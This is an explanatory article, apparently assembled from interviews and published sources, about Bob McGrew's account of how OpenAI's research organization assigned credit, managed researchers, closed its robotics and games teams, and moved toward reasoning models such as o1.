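# Bob McGrew's account of how OpenAI's research organization worked

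## McGrew's role at OpenAI and the interviews that record his account

Bob McGrew is a software engineer and manager who ran research at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, until the autumn of 2024. OpenAI was a small nonprofit that wrote academic papers when he arrived, and by the time he left, hundreds of millions of people were using its language models, programs that write text and code on request. He has since explained in a series of long interviews how the lab made that change, including who chose the projects, how researchers shared credit, and why some lines of work lost out. How reliable his explanations are depends on the role he held at the time, which the interviewers often get wrong.

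McGrew came to AI from business software. Joe Lonsdale knew him at Stanford and hired him as the second engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir. In *Ep 66* (Lonsdale, 2023), Lonsdale says McGrew interned at PayPal in its early days, then worked on Palantir's first products for the intelligence agencies and went on to lead its engineering. (Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, calls him an "early engineer" at PayPal.) After Palantir, McGrew wanted to found a robotics company. He recalls in Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future* that he talked his way into a friend's nonprofit, where he never had a badge, and learned deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, by teaching a robot to play checkers from camera images. The robot could pick up and move the pieces, but he concluded that a business was a long way off, and went to OpenAI mainly to learn. Lonsdale says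 he worked there part-time in 2016 and full-time in 2017.

### The models and the vocabulary

OpenAI's GPT models are neural networks that learn by guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, led the work on GPT-1 in 2018. The largest and most expensive stage of making a model is pre-training, in which the model learns by guessing the next word throughout a huge body of text. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew says a pre-training run occupies a whole data center for months.

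Pre-training follows scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model improves predictably as compute, data and size grow. McGrew's version is that a model's intelligence is "log linear" in the compute that goes into training it. Write C for compute and I for intelligence, and this is I = a + b log C. Going from C to 10C always adds the same amount, b log 10, however large C already is. So each further step costs ten times as much as the one before. (Researchers usually measure the error in the model's predictions; "intelligence" is McGrew's looser word.)

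In Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), a translated transcript of another interview, McGrew says effective compute increased about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He thinks a two- or threefold gain from algorithms is already impressive, so the remaining factor of thirty or more has to come from chips and data centers, which take years to build. A tenfold increase is half a generation on this logarithmic scale, roughly where he places GPT-3.5.

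Post-training comes after pre-training and shapes how the model behaves. McGrew uses the term mostly for shaping the model's personality, which he thinks depends more on human judgment than on compute. Many others in the field use it for everything after pre-training.

Reasoning models came last. McGrew compares their work to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do only with scratch paper. A model's scratch paper is its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes on the way to an answer. People rarely publish their own scratch work, so a model cannot learn much of it by copying. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, until it produced long and useful chains by itself. The computing power a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. A lab can increase it without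 building a new data center, since a model that works on an answer for hours instead of a second or so uses roughly ten thousand times as much. McGrew told the same interviewers that o1 amounted to a hundredfold gain in effective compute over GPT-4, a rough comparison for which he gave no measurements.

| Date | Release | Who directed research, and McGrew's place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | Ilya Sutskever the main influence; McGrew in robotics |
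| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Sutskever and Dario Amodei; McGrew in robotics |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Sutskever and Amodei; McGrew in the internal discussions |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Mira Murati the executive over research; McGrew a manager under her, exact title uncertain |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | As above; McGrew is vice president of research by August |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | McGrew, as chief research officer |

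### When he took charge

OpenAI's statements narrow down when McGrew's leadership began, though no single announcement marks it. In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Amodei, its vice president of research, who went on to co-found the rival lab Anthropic. It also announced that Murati would become senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2022), credited her in *OpenAI leadership team update* with having led all three functions and promoted her to chief technology officer. Neither the 2020 notice nor Altman's update, which covered only the top tier, mentions McGrew. He may well have been managing researchers by then, but Murati was the executive responsible for research.

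Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces the farewell note in which Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, thanked McGrew for having been his manager "over my career at OpenAI". Zoph joined just before ChatGPT, so McGrew was managing at least Zoph from about late 2022. Lonsdale introduced McGrew as vice president of research on August 18, 2023. That title does not prove that he ran the whole department, because Zoph was also a vice president of research. Altman's note on the 2024 departures shows that McGrew did run it, because Altman wrote that Mark Chen would now "lead the research org" and that this had been the "long-term succession plan for Bob someday".

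Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) lists McGrew as chief research officer, his last title, on September 25, 2024. He therefore got that title within the thirteen months after the Lonsdale interview.

This contradicts several introductions. The host of the Redpoint podcast said McGrew had been chief research officer for six and a half years, which would put the appointment in 2018, when Amodei and Sutskever were setting the direction. Murati gave six and a half years as her own time at the company, so perhaps the host confused the two. Sequoia's written summary calls him chief technology officer, which was Murati's job. Wallstreetcn's headline calls him chief scientist, a post held by Sutskever and then by Jakub Pachocki.

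McGrew's role varied across the events he describes. He worked on the robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube, and he watched from close by as colleagues trained a system to play Dota 2, a team-based video game. When GPT-3 was new, he was in the room with Amodei, Sutskever and Radford. But he told Y Combinator that the research leadership set the lab's opinions about what to do, and the early leaders he named were Sutskever and Amodei. OpenAI's 2020 notice is consistent with this. He was therefore well placed to observe decisions before 2021 but probably did not make them. His exact authority is hardest to determine for the period that includes GPT-4.

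McGrew was in charge of o1 as a head of department would be. Y Combinator describes him in its publicity as having led the development of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI lists him under executive leadership in its published credits for o1, next to Altman and Murati. It names other people as leaders of the reasoning research, including Pachocki, Chen and Jerry Tworek, the overall lead. McGrew can speak with authority about why the lab put people and compute behind reasoning, but he heard about how the method came together technically as a manager, from the people who did the work.

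### Leaving

McGrew resigned on September 25, 2024, within hours of Murati and on the same day as Zoph. In a note that Neowin reproduces, he told colleagues that it was time for a break and that there was "no better capstone" to his work than shipping o1, which had been released in preview thirteen days earlier. He would stay two months to help Chen, the new senior vice president of research, and Pachocki, the chief scientist. In March 2025, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* reported that Chen had also taken over McGrew's old title.

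He gave a longer explanation on the Redpoint podcast that December. He said the timing of his departure was no coincidence, because the lab had set out a research program of pre-training, multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) and reasoning, and with o1 he felt he had done most of what he came to do. He also said the job had been hard, and he thought the next generation should take it over.

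Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, discussed the resignations in the context of the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, the later exits of Sutskever and the co-founder John Schulman, and a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. McGrew gave none of these as a reason for leaving. Altman wrote that the three had decided independently and amicably, and that Murati's timing made it sensible to announce everything at once, though he also said Chen's succession was "happening sooner than we thought". McGrew's reasons are consistent with the timing, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, people rarely air grievances in farewell notes, so the absence of any proves little.

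### The interviews

Five long conversations carry most of his account.

- August 2023, with Lonsdale. This is the only one from his time in the job. It deals with how OpenAI trained GPT-4, the biases in ChatGPT's answers, and what persuaded him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, was achievable.
- December 18, 2024, on Redpoint's podcast, which lists it as Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 51* (2024). It has the most on OpenAI's organization: its repeated changes of purpose, which he calls refoundings, the turn to language models, and his reasons for going.
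- January 31, 2025, with Garry Tan, in Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future* (2025). He covers the robot hand and Dota 2, compares the lab's culture with those of its rivals at Google, and tells the story of a robotics paper that carried the organization's name.
- June 17, 2025, on Sequoia's Training Data; the date comes from a second transcript, *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* (2025). Here he explains the single job title for researchers and engineers, and what he learned about managing very talented people.
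- September 2025, on Y Combinator's Lightcone. The main subject is Palantir and its practice of sending engineers to work inside customers' organizations, so it adds less about OpenAI.

The hosts are friendly to McGrew. Redpoint and Sequoia are venture capital firms, Y Combinator funds start-ups, and Tan and Lonsdale both know him from Palantir. One of Sequoia's interviewers told him that the feedback on him as a manager was "exceptional" before asking what he had learned from managing. None of the hosts challenges his account with a colleague's differing recollection.

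He also has a financial interest in some of the subjects he discusses. On Sequoia's program he recommended two kinds of business, giving Distyl and Outtake as examples. He disclosed that he had invested in both and said that OpenAI had used Outtake's security product. In 2025 he became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new AI company (techyes, *Former OpenAI CRO joins competitor*). He told Redpoint and Sequoia that it was a good time to start a robotics company, and he later co-founded one, Arda. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Arda is building a video model that analyzes factory footage and uses it to train robots to run plants. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* that by October 2026 the company had raised $232 million at a valuation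 of $1.5 billion and had the defense manufacturer Anduril as a user.

These interests bear more on his forecasts than on whether a 2018 paper had one author or twenty, although anyone raising money and hiring researchers gains from a reputation for having managed them well. Errors of memory are probably a bigger problem. He told Redpoint that GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by six months, when the gap was three and a half. He repeats some stories almost word for word in different interviews, such as how the researcher Aditya Ramesh spent eighteen months or more trying to get a neural network to draw a skating pink panda. The repetition suggests that his memory of these stories is settled, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

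Sequoia's transcript is clean, but the one for the Tan interview is automatic and sometimes confuses the speakers. The fullest text of the Redpoint conversation is a machine translation back into English. It needs checking against TubeGraph's time-stamped notes on the original recording, which are also machine-generated. In the notes, McGrew names pre-training, multimodality and reasoning as the challenges on the way to human-level AI. The translation has "failure modes" instead of "multimodality", and it gives Pachocki's name as "Pichai".

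Another discrepancy concerns McGrew's own role. In the translation, he claims to have designed OpenAI as a mirror of academia, a place where collaboration could thrive. TubeGraph's version of the remark, at about fifty-five minutes, describes the research organization without naming a designer. The lab had adopted some of the habits he describes before he ran anything there. For example, he told Sequoia that the shared job title predated him and that he believed it was Greg Brockman's idea.

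## Teams, job titles and credit: the robotics paper signed "OpenAI"

The first name on a machine learning paper usually belongs to whoever did most of the work. It is also the most visible, because other researchers cite the paper as "Smith et al.", which leaves out the co-authors' names. In his interview with Y Combinator, McGrew recalled that the team on one of OpenAI's early robotics papers did not want to fight over who would be listed first, so it asked people to cite the paper as the work of OpenAI.

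Two papers fit his description. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes training a robot hand in simulation and then having it turn a real block to a chosen position. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports work on the puzzle with the same kind of hand. Both author lines start with "OpenAI" and then list individuals alphabetically, apart from one swapped pair in 2019. There are sixteen names in 2018 and eighteen in 2019, and McGrew is the fifth person named on each.

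The 2018 footnote only links to a ready-made citation, while the 2019 footnote reads "Please cite as OpenAI et al.", which is nearly the phrase McGrew remembers. But the practice is older than that wording, because the 2019 paper lists the 2018 one in its references with OpenAI as first author. So the "early" paper is most likely the one from 2018, and McGrew was right to tell Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had done this with "some papers". The idea seems to have been new to the team in 2018. Many of the same people wrote another paper that year, about simulated robot tasks, and signed it in the usual way, with Matthias Plappert first and McGrew fourth.

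The request depended on outside researchers following a footnote, and they did not always do so. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later paper on robot hands, lists OpenAI first in its references to both papers. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) omits the company's name and starts the Rubik's Cube entry with Ilge Akkaya. Anyone who shortens that entry will write "Akkaya et al.", which gives the first-author credit that the team had tried to abolish to the person whose surname comes first in the alphabet. Two citing papers are too few to show how often this happened.

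### Why a collaborator becomes a rival

Many of OpenAI's early researchers came from universities, and McGrew thinks they brought with them a bad habit of guarding credit. In the Redpoint conversation that Wallstreetcn translated, he said that people trained in academia may avoid working together because it dilutes their share of the result. Two people on the same problem then seem like competitors, when together they could finish it twice as fast. He told Sequoia that in academia a principal investigator has "his team", people compete for the first and last places on the paper, and nobody cares about the names in between.

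The habit is rational. Suppose a researcher could solve a problem alone in two years, or in one year with an equally good colleague. The lab plainly wants them to collaborate, but the researcher would be trading a certain first authorship for an even chance of one, and might well prefer to work alone. Putting the company's name first removes that loss. McGrew accepts that people will still want credit. He told Y Combinator that the aim was to channel that desire into building a reputation inside the company, where everybody knew who the great researchers were.

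This arrangement benefits the lab more than its junior staff. A young researcher can show a first-author paper to the next employer, but the good opinion of colleagues is much harder to demonstrate outside the lab. McGrew had less to lose than most because he arrived with a career at Palantir behind him.

Akkaya and colleagues end the Rubik's Cube paper with a list of everyone's contributions by topic, which gave outsiders another way to find out who had done what. Andrychowicz, Plappert and Raphael Ribas developed the first version of the central algorithm; Arthur Petron and Jonas Schneider built the physical robot; Wojciech Zaremba led the team. McGrew appears once, among six people who led aspects of the project and set research directions. Two months later, a team outside McGrew's group, the one behind OpenAI's game-playing system, used almost the same format. *Dota 2 with Large Scale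 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the entire team, lists the main contributors to each area alphabetically, and names Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the people who set the research direction.

He also says OpenAI tried to be as "Catholic" as possible about authorship by putting everybody's name on the paper. The 2018 paper fell a little short of this. In the acknowledgements, Andrychowicz and colleagues thank "a former OpenAI employee" for repairing hardware and contributing to the software that controls the hand's joints. The person may have asked to stay anonymous, but an inclusive policy ought to recognize this kind of engineering work.

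McGrew thinks universities are good at letting small groups try out crazy ideas, and his complaint is about incentives, not academics themselves. That helps explain his "mirror of academia" remark, by which he almost certainly meant a mirror image, with the incentives reversed. The host's follow-up question describes him as contrasting OpenAI with academia, and TubeGraph's notes also contrast OpenAI's collaboration with academia's concern with credit.

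McGrew told Sequoia that the lab "struggled with this a lot", and that signing papers as OpenAI worked well "for a time" but wasn't always possible and didn't always make sense. He gave no date or example of a paper where it failed.

### One title for researchers and engineers

The shared job title, "member of technical staff", was meant to remove another source of rank. McGrew contrasts this with Google Brain, the Google research group where many of OpenAI's first researchers had worked. There, he says, people with doctorates were researchers, and people without them were software engineers who prepared the data and wrote the implementation.

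McGrew thinks this split damaged the research as well as people's feelings. Researchers felt they could not work on data code themselves, and he believes nobody understands how a system limits an experiment without having written some of it. He borrows a comparison from Paul Graham, the essayist who co-founded Y Combinator, that the resistance of the paint partly determines what picture a painter can make. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who wrote his own programs for collecting text "from the very beginning". A language model can only learn from the text it gets, so deciding what to collect is part of the research. McGrew attributes Radford's talent to his close attention to what a body of data might make possible.

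The contribution list for the Rubik's Cube paper supports his account, at least for his own team. Schneider helped to build the robot, wrote software for it, worked on the computing infrastructure and set research directions. Mateusz Litwin improved the training algorithm and the simulated robot, worked on the infrastructure and helped to write the paper. Petron built hardware and also helped with the writing. In a lab with a strict division between researchers and engineers, these jobs would have gone to different people. It is harder to tell how much job titles mattered, since eighteen people working on one robot hand would probably have shared the work whatever their titles were.

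McGrew thinks the job title also put people without doctorates on an equal footing with everyone else. He names Radford and Aditya Ramesh, who built the image generator DALL-E, and says they learned their trade at OpenAI. Somebody still had to hire them and give them time and computers, but the title could remove an excuse for treating them as assistants once they arrived.

### Artists, trust and dismissal

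McGrew's idea of management comes largely from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, who liked to say that engineers are artists. An engineer has something in mind and uses code to make it real. McGrew says that each time the company needs that engineer to fix bugs, the artist inside is a little sadder. He thinks a manager can still run an engineering group through a process that treats people as more or less interchangeable. He thinks this fails with researchers, whom he calls "100x artists", because only attachment to their own vision gets them through years of work that may not succeed.

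Radford preferred to work alone, late at night, while Sutskever and Pachocki had broad visions, helped other people past obstacles and shaped the plan for the whole company. A manager who judged all three by one measure, such as how many colleagues they had helped or what they had built alone, would have undervalued at least one of them.

A lab whose researchers work like artists still has to produce one thing. McGrew says a manager's loyalty to the staff matters little on most days, but a great deal when the manager has to ask for something painful. Early in a researcher's career, the request may be to work on a Sunday instead of playing basketball. Later, it is to hand a cherished project to someone else, or to share credit for a breakthrough the researcher could have reached alone, because two or three strong people would reach it sooner.

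McGrew argues that people agree to this only if they believe the manager wants what is best for them. He also learned from his time with Karp that very talented people often have crippling weaknesses that everyone around them can see but they cannot. When their careers collapse, he thinks it is nearly always their own doing, because the right choice was obvious to others but too frightening for them to make. A manager they trust can sometimes talk them through it.

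He applies the same rule to dismissals. Whatever he tells someone has to be best for that person as well as for the company. If he has spent enough time to be sure that someone will not succeed in a role, telling them so and letting them look for a better place is in their interest.

This advice is humane, but it assumes that the two interests coincide, and in the dispute over credit they may not. A researcher who could have made the discovery alone gives something up by sharing it, even though trust may persuade that person to accept the loss and a good manager may make up for it later with a better project or more computing power. On dismissals, too, McGrew is giving the manager's side. The person being dismissed might have disagreed about whether the time allowed was enough.

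### How OpenAI gave credit for GPT-4 and o1

After its robotics work ended, OpenAI also signed the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with its own name, but the list of contributors at the back had changed a great deal. It divides people into teams, including one for vision and one for long context, the model's ability to handle long stretches of text. Each team has "core contributors", who get a named role, and the long-context team also has lists for particular jobs. The list for the low-level code that runs on the chips contains only one name, Phil Tillet.

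The vision team has fourteen core contributors, all of them leads or co-leads. They include an initial prototype lead, a data lead, a GPU performance lead and a lead for safety evaluations. Four people share the role of "overall vision co-lead", while Christine McLeavey is the team lead and Mark Chen, who later succeeded McGrew, is a team co-lead. All four core contributors to long context are also leads or co-leads, and names are still listed alphabetically.

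In 2018 the robotics team dealt with the fight over first place in the author line by giving it to nobody, but by 2023 OpenAI was giving many people a first place in the GPT-4 list. This looks like the approach McGrew recommended to Sequoia after conceding that the author line was not a general answer. He suggested finding out what each person wants and arranging the work so that everyone gets some of it and the parts still fit together. He has not discussed the GPT-4 list in those terms, so the connection is a guess.

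The list also qualifies McGrew's account of the single job title. Hyeonwoo Noh was the vision team's research lead and Raul Puri its engineering lead, so the lab evidently still treated research and engineering as separate kinds of work. But both were overall co-leads, which fits McGrew's explanation that the title was meant to give researchers and engineers equal standing.

The o1 credits showed OpenAI's hierarchy more openly, listing executives such as McGrew under their own heading and Tworek above the other research leaders. In 2019 Tworek had been thirteenth in the alphabetical list, and his credited work included the simulated Rubik's Cube. Pachocki, another o1 research leader, was sixth in the 2018 list. Their rise fits McGrew's claim that reputation inside the lab counted for more than a place on a paper, but it is weak evidence because anyone the system overlooked would not appear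 among o1's leaders.

### Calvin French-Owen's description

McGrew's account can be checked against "Reflections on OpenAI", published in July 2025 by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer with no stake in McGrew's reputation. French-Owen had left OpenAI in the middle of that year after just over a year there. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000 in that time, which put French-Owen among the longest-serving 30 percent.

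French-Owen agrees with McGrew about how much freedom researchers had. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that when he asked about the plan for the next quarter, the answer was "this doesn't exist". A handful of people would start something without asking permission, and a team formed around it if it showed promise. He compared each researcher to a "mini-executive", which is close to McGrew's picture of artists pursuing their own visions. French-Owen was describing OpenAI when it was many times larger than it had been when it built the robot hand.

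French-Owen also saw research and engineering overlap. In the passages that Willison reproduces, he writes that most ideas begin as small experiments and that the promising ones go into a bigger training run, where the work resembles engineering a very large computer system. His own team built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*, it had eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing roles and a project manager. French-Owen counts the engineers and researchers separately, so people at OpenAI in 2025 still distinguished between them, whatever job titles were in their contracts.

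His account is less flattering than McGrew's on one point, because he found that all this initiative led separate groups to build much the same thing. McGrew's whole case for managing credit is that it gets strong people to work together instead of racing each other. The duplication suggests that goodwill and a common title were not enough to bring people together at OpenAI's new size. It doesn't prove that they were fighting over credit, since groups in a company that triples in a year may not know about one another.

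French-Owen joined around the middle of 2024, a few months before McGrew resigned and almost six years after the first paper signed "OpenAI". So he was in no position to see whether that signature prevented a quarrel, or how McGrew persuaded anyone to give up a project.

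## Choosing what to work on: language models over robotics, then reasoning

French-Owen's colleagues could start a project without asking anyone, but they could not take it far without computing power, which the leadership controlled. McGrew explained to Y Combinator how OpenAI chose what to work on by contrasting it with two labs owned by Google. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had a big plan and hired researchers to carry it out. Google Brain set out to rebuild academia by bringing in very talented people, giving them plenty of resources and no instructions, and hoping that products would come out. They did, he added, though not necessarily at Google. OpenAI was more like a start-up. It left some room for exploratory research, but its leaders, Sutskever above all, had firm opinions about what needed doing. One thing they considered about any idea was whether it got better with scale.

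McGrew called his sketch of DeepMind a caricature, and his sketch of Google Brain is no fairer. His picture of OpenAI also seems too neat for the earliest years. Jakub Pachocki joined in early 2017, and in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* he remembers a "very academic lab" with many ideas and little interest in practical scaling, much like Google Brain as McGrew describes it. Pachocki thinks the change came with the GPT models, when the lab realized it had to buy enormous computers and began to judge basic research by whether it would scale. So OpenAI probably grew into the middle way that McGrew describes.

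### What Dota 2, the robot hand and DALL-E taught

Two big projects dominated the early lab, and one was building an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Researchers had long measured progress by games, and after a computer beat the best Go players, video games were the next step up in difficulty. DeepMind took on StarCraft. McGrew says the "secret idea" of the Dota 2 project was to feed a neural network huge amounts of experience and let it generalize. The project's success convinced the lab that scale was the way to improve AI.

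His own team then applied the same idea to the robot hand, hoping that a network trained in sufficiently complicated surroundings would cope with situations outside its training. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the model controlling the hand had accumulated 13,000 years of experience. The best version solved the cube only 20 to 60 percent of the time, but it could recover when researchers tied the hand's fingers together or put a leather glove on it.

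Meanwhile, Radford was testing whether a transformer, the network design now used in nearly all language models, could learn to write coherent text only by guessing the next word. McGrew says nobody expected this to work and that Radford had to persevere for years. After GPT-1 looked promising, the lab combined it with lessons from the other two projects: train on more data, make the data more varied, and look for generalization. McGrew says this led to GPT-2 and its successors.

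But scale only helps something that already works. McGrew's example is DALL-E's skating panda, which took Ramesh up to two years to get clearly working. About a year in, Sutskever showed McGrew one attempt. McGrew could make out some pink at the top and some white at the bottom, and was not convinced.

He treats getting an idea to work and scaling it as separate problems. Once there is a scaling law, a lab can increase the compute or improve the law itself. In the formula I = a + b log C, an algorithm that makes training k times as efficient has the same effect as multiplying C by k, so it adds b log k at every size. A change that raises the slope b is worth more, because its benefit increases with compute. But a project that doesn't work yet has no scaling law to measure. When DALL-E had produced only a pink blur, a manager who insisted on evidence of scaling would have stopped it, so the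 leaders had to rely on their opinion of the idea and of the person behind it.

### Closing the robotics and games teams

In the Redpoint conversation that Wallstreetcn translated, the hosts asked McGrew to name an important decision that few people knew about, and he named the decision to concentrate on language models. OpenAI closed exploratory projects, including the robotics and games teams, and moved people to language and other generative models. He called the decision critical, controversial and "very painful".

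McGrew did not say when the robotics and games teams ended. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat in 2021 that the lab had decided in October 2020 to stop working on robotics. Some later reports put the closure in 2021, when the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. The games team probably broke up around December 2019, when its Dota 2 paper came out, or in the following year. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's researchers had seen GPT-3 by January 2020 and immediately started a project to teach it to code. The leadership therefore had about nine months to consider GPT-3 before it decided to stop working on robotics.

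Some of the pain came from people having to change their jobs. Zaremba, who had led the robot-hand team, also still believed in its approach, and said that a robotics company would probably have carried on. He changed his mind about continuing because text was plentiful, while a robot had to generate its own data, and he had come to think that pre-training gave a model "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". OpenAI gave a different reason in its statement, saying that reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's output guide its training, was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that money played a part too, since robotics is expensive and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company.

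McGrew's endorsement of the decision carries some weight because it ended work on the robotic hand, which he had been part of, and he had once wanted to found a robotics company. Later events mostly support the decision, though nobody can know what the old team would have done with GPT-3's budget. He says simulators handle hard objects well but cloth and cardboard badly, which would have limited a team that trained its robots in simulation. He also points out that OpenAI spent years on one puzzle, while the start-up Physical Intelligence has taken months to teach robots a variety of jobs, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates, by building on language and vision models. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that OpenAI was hiring for robotics again by June 2024.

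The reorganization also made people who knew reinforcement learning available for work on language models, though McGrew doesn't mention this. Jerry Tworek went from the simulated Rubik's Cube to Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write code, and then to o1. Ilge Akkaya, who is listed first on the Rubik's Cube paper, also worked on o1, according to Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with her and two colleagues. Pachocki came from the Dota 2 project. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Tworek thinks the order mattered because systems that learned games from scratch had quick reactions but no knowledge of the world. In his view, pre-training supplies that knowledge, and reinforcement learning can then add skills to it.

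### When work on reasoning began

McGrew dates the beginnings of o1 to just after GPT-3. He says OpenAI was starting to experiment with test-time compute in 2020 and "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021, after Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic had left. The preview of o1 came out in September 2024, so by his account the work took more than three years.

Other accounts put the decisive step later. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen said OpenAI had bet on reasoning "more than two years ago", meaning by late 2023. He called it a "very unpopular bet", because pre-training and post-training were both going well and people saw no reason to invest in something else. Tworek remembers a handful of "dreamers" who wanted to add reinforcement learning to language models while everyone else was betting on larger pre-training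 runs. The project was known as Q-Star and then Strawberry. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* dates the first leak to November 2023, when word got out of a model that could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources.

These dates are compatible with McGrew's if he means when the idea arose and Chen means when OpenAI committed people and chips to it. *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* also provides some evidence for the earlier work. It lists a project on mathematical word problems between the release of Codex in August 2021 and another release in March 2022. The project used verifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a solution is correct. One model writes many solutions and the verifier picks the best, which uses more compute on the answer without making the first model bigger. McGrew's account is the only evidence for the 2020 experiments.

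Progress on reasoning was easier to see than progress on DALL-E had been. Pachocki says mathematics became the lab's "North Star" because a problem can be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. The lab also tracked the models' results in programming contests. Chen remembers walking into a meeting and learning that the models had overtaken him; they overtook Pachocki a month or two later. Such results must have helped the supporters of an unpopular project, though these tests favored a particular kind of ability. The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) describes o1 as "a tech demo good at puzzles" in its introduction to an interview with Tworek, a much more modest assessment than McGrew's claim that o1 was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4.

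### Why reasoning did not have to wait for a data center

McGrew's figures show why the lab wanted another way to improve its models. Effective compute increases a hundredfold between GPT generations. If better algorithms provide a threefold gain, hardware and longer training have to provide the remaining factor of about 33. A lab that doubles the length of the training run still needs almost 17 times the computing power, which requires a new data center.

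Reasoning instead adds compute while the model is answering. McGrew estimates that this can mean 10,000 times as much compute, which turns a 3-second answer into one that takes 30,000 seconds, or a little over 8 hours. If each generation is a 100-fold increase in compute, that would be worth two generations. The comparison is loose, because compute used for answering isn't interchangeable with compute used for training, and McGrew says the model has to make real use of the time. A lab also pays for a training run only once, but it pays for long thinking every time somebody asks a question.

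The extra compute was especially attractive for agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. McGrew's rule of thumb is that going from 90 to 99 percent reliability, and then from 99 to 99.9 percent, each requires increasing compute about tenfold. Before reasoning models, the only way to add that much compute was to train a bigger model. The new method also had obvious improvements left. During training, the o1 team already wanted the model to use tools while thinking, but this was hard to build and arrived only with o3, in April 2025. McGrew expected such obvious gains to run out.

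His estimate of what algorithms contribute now looks low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Two years at that rate would give a factor of 36, more than McGrew's figures leave for hardware. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

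The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an algorithmic gain. McGrew was talking about pre-training, where he thought a threefold gain was impressive. But if o1 was equivalent to a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, and OpenAI achieved that with a new training method instead of a new data center, then reasoning was itself an algorithmic gain, far larger than any he allowed for.

### Was the roadmap obvious?

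McGrew says the rest of the plan was clear once GPT-3 existed. The lab would make models larger, make them multimodal, and find a way to use reinforcement learning on them. In his view, the only change between 2021 and 2024 was that people became able to do it. He told Redpoint that the outcome felt "a bit fated".

Evidence from the time supports part of this. VentureBeat cites a 2020 MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI had a team testing how far it could get with ever more data and compute. The lab was also developing a system trained on images, text and other data, which its leaders considered the most promising path to AGI. McGrew adds that two people were already working on a model that could operate a computer before the split with Anthropic. One left for Anthropic, and the other stayed and built OpenAI's version, Operator.

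The evidence is weaker for reasoning, and it doesn't show that people agreed. McGrew says the turn to language models was controversial, and Chen says much the same about reasoning. Pachocki, who now sets the lab's scientific direction, had expected generated video to be the first big success. He thought OpenAI would then have to make trade-offs to keep its long-term research on text going. A roadmap can seem obvious to the few people close to GPT-3 and still be a gamble to everyone whose project has to close. McGrew was one of those few, and the lab followed the plan he describes, so he is more likely to remember the ideas that worked than the ones that seemed equally obvious and failed.

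The journalist Karen Hao goes further. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* summarizes her position as being that the path the industry took was not inevitable, and discusses this alongside the problems with scaling, such as the demand for data and the strain on electricity grids. McGrew is mostly answering a narrower question, which is what a lab that wanted AGI and already believed in scale should do next. He can be right about that without showing that the lab had to start with that goal and that belief. Hao's case is stronger if algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, because a lab could have put more of its effort into reducing the compute it needed. Even so, a lab that both scaled up and improved its algorithms would have got further than one that gave up scale, and a competitive company would find that advantage hard to ignore.

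Choices like OpenAI's also look inevitable afterwards, because when nobody funds the alternatives, there is little evidence that they could have worked. Tworek complains that all the big labs now do the same thing and that researchers with other ideas have almost nowhere to go.

### Choosing projects after McGrew

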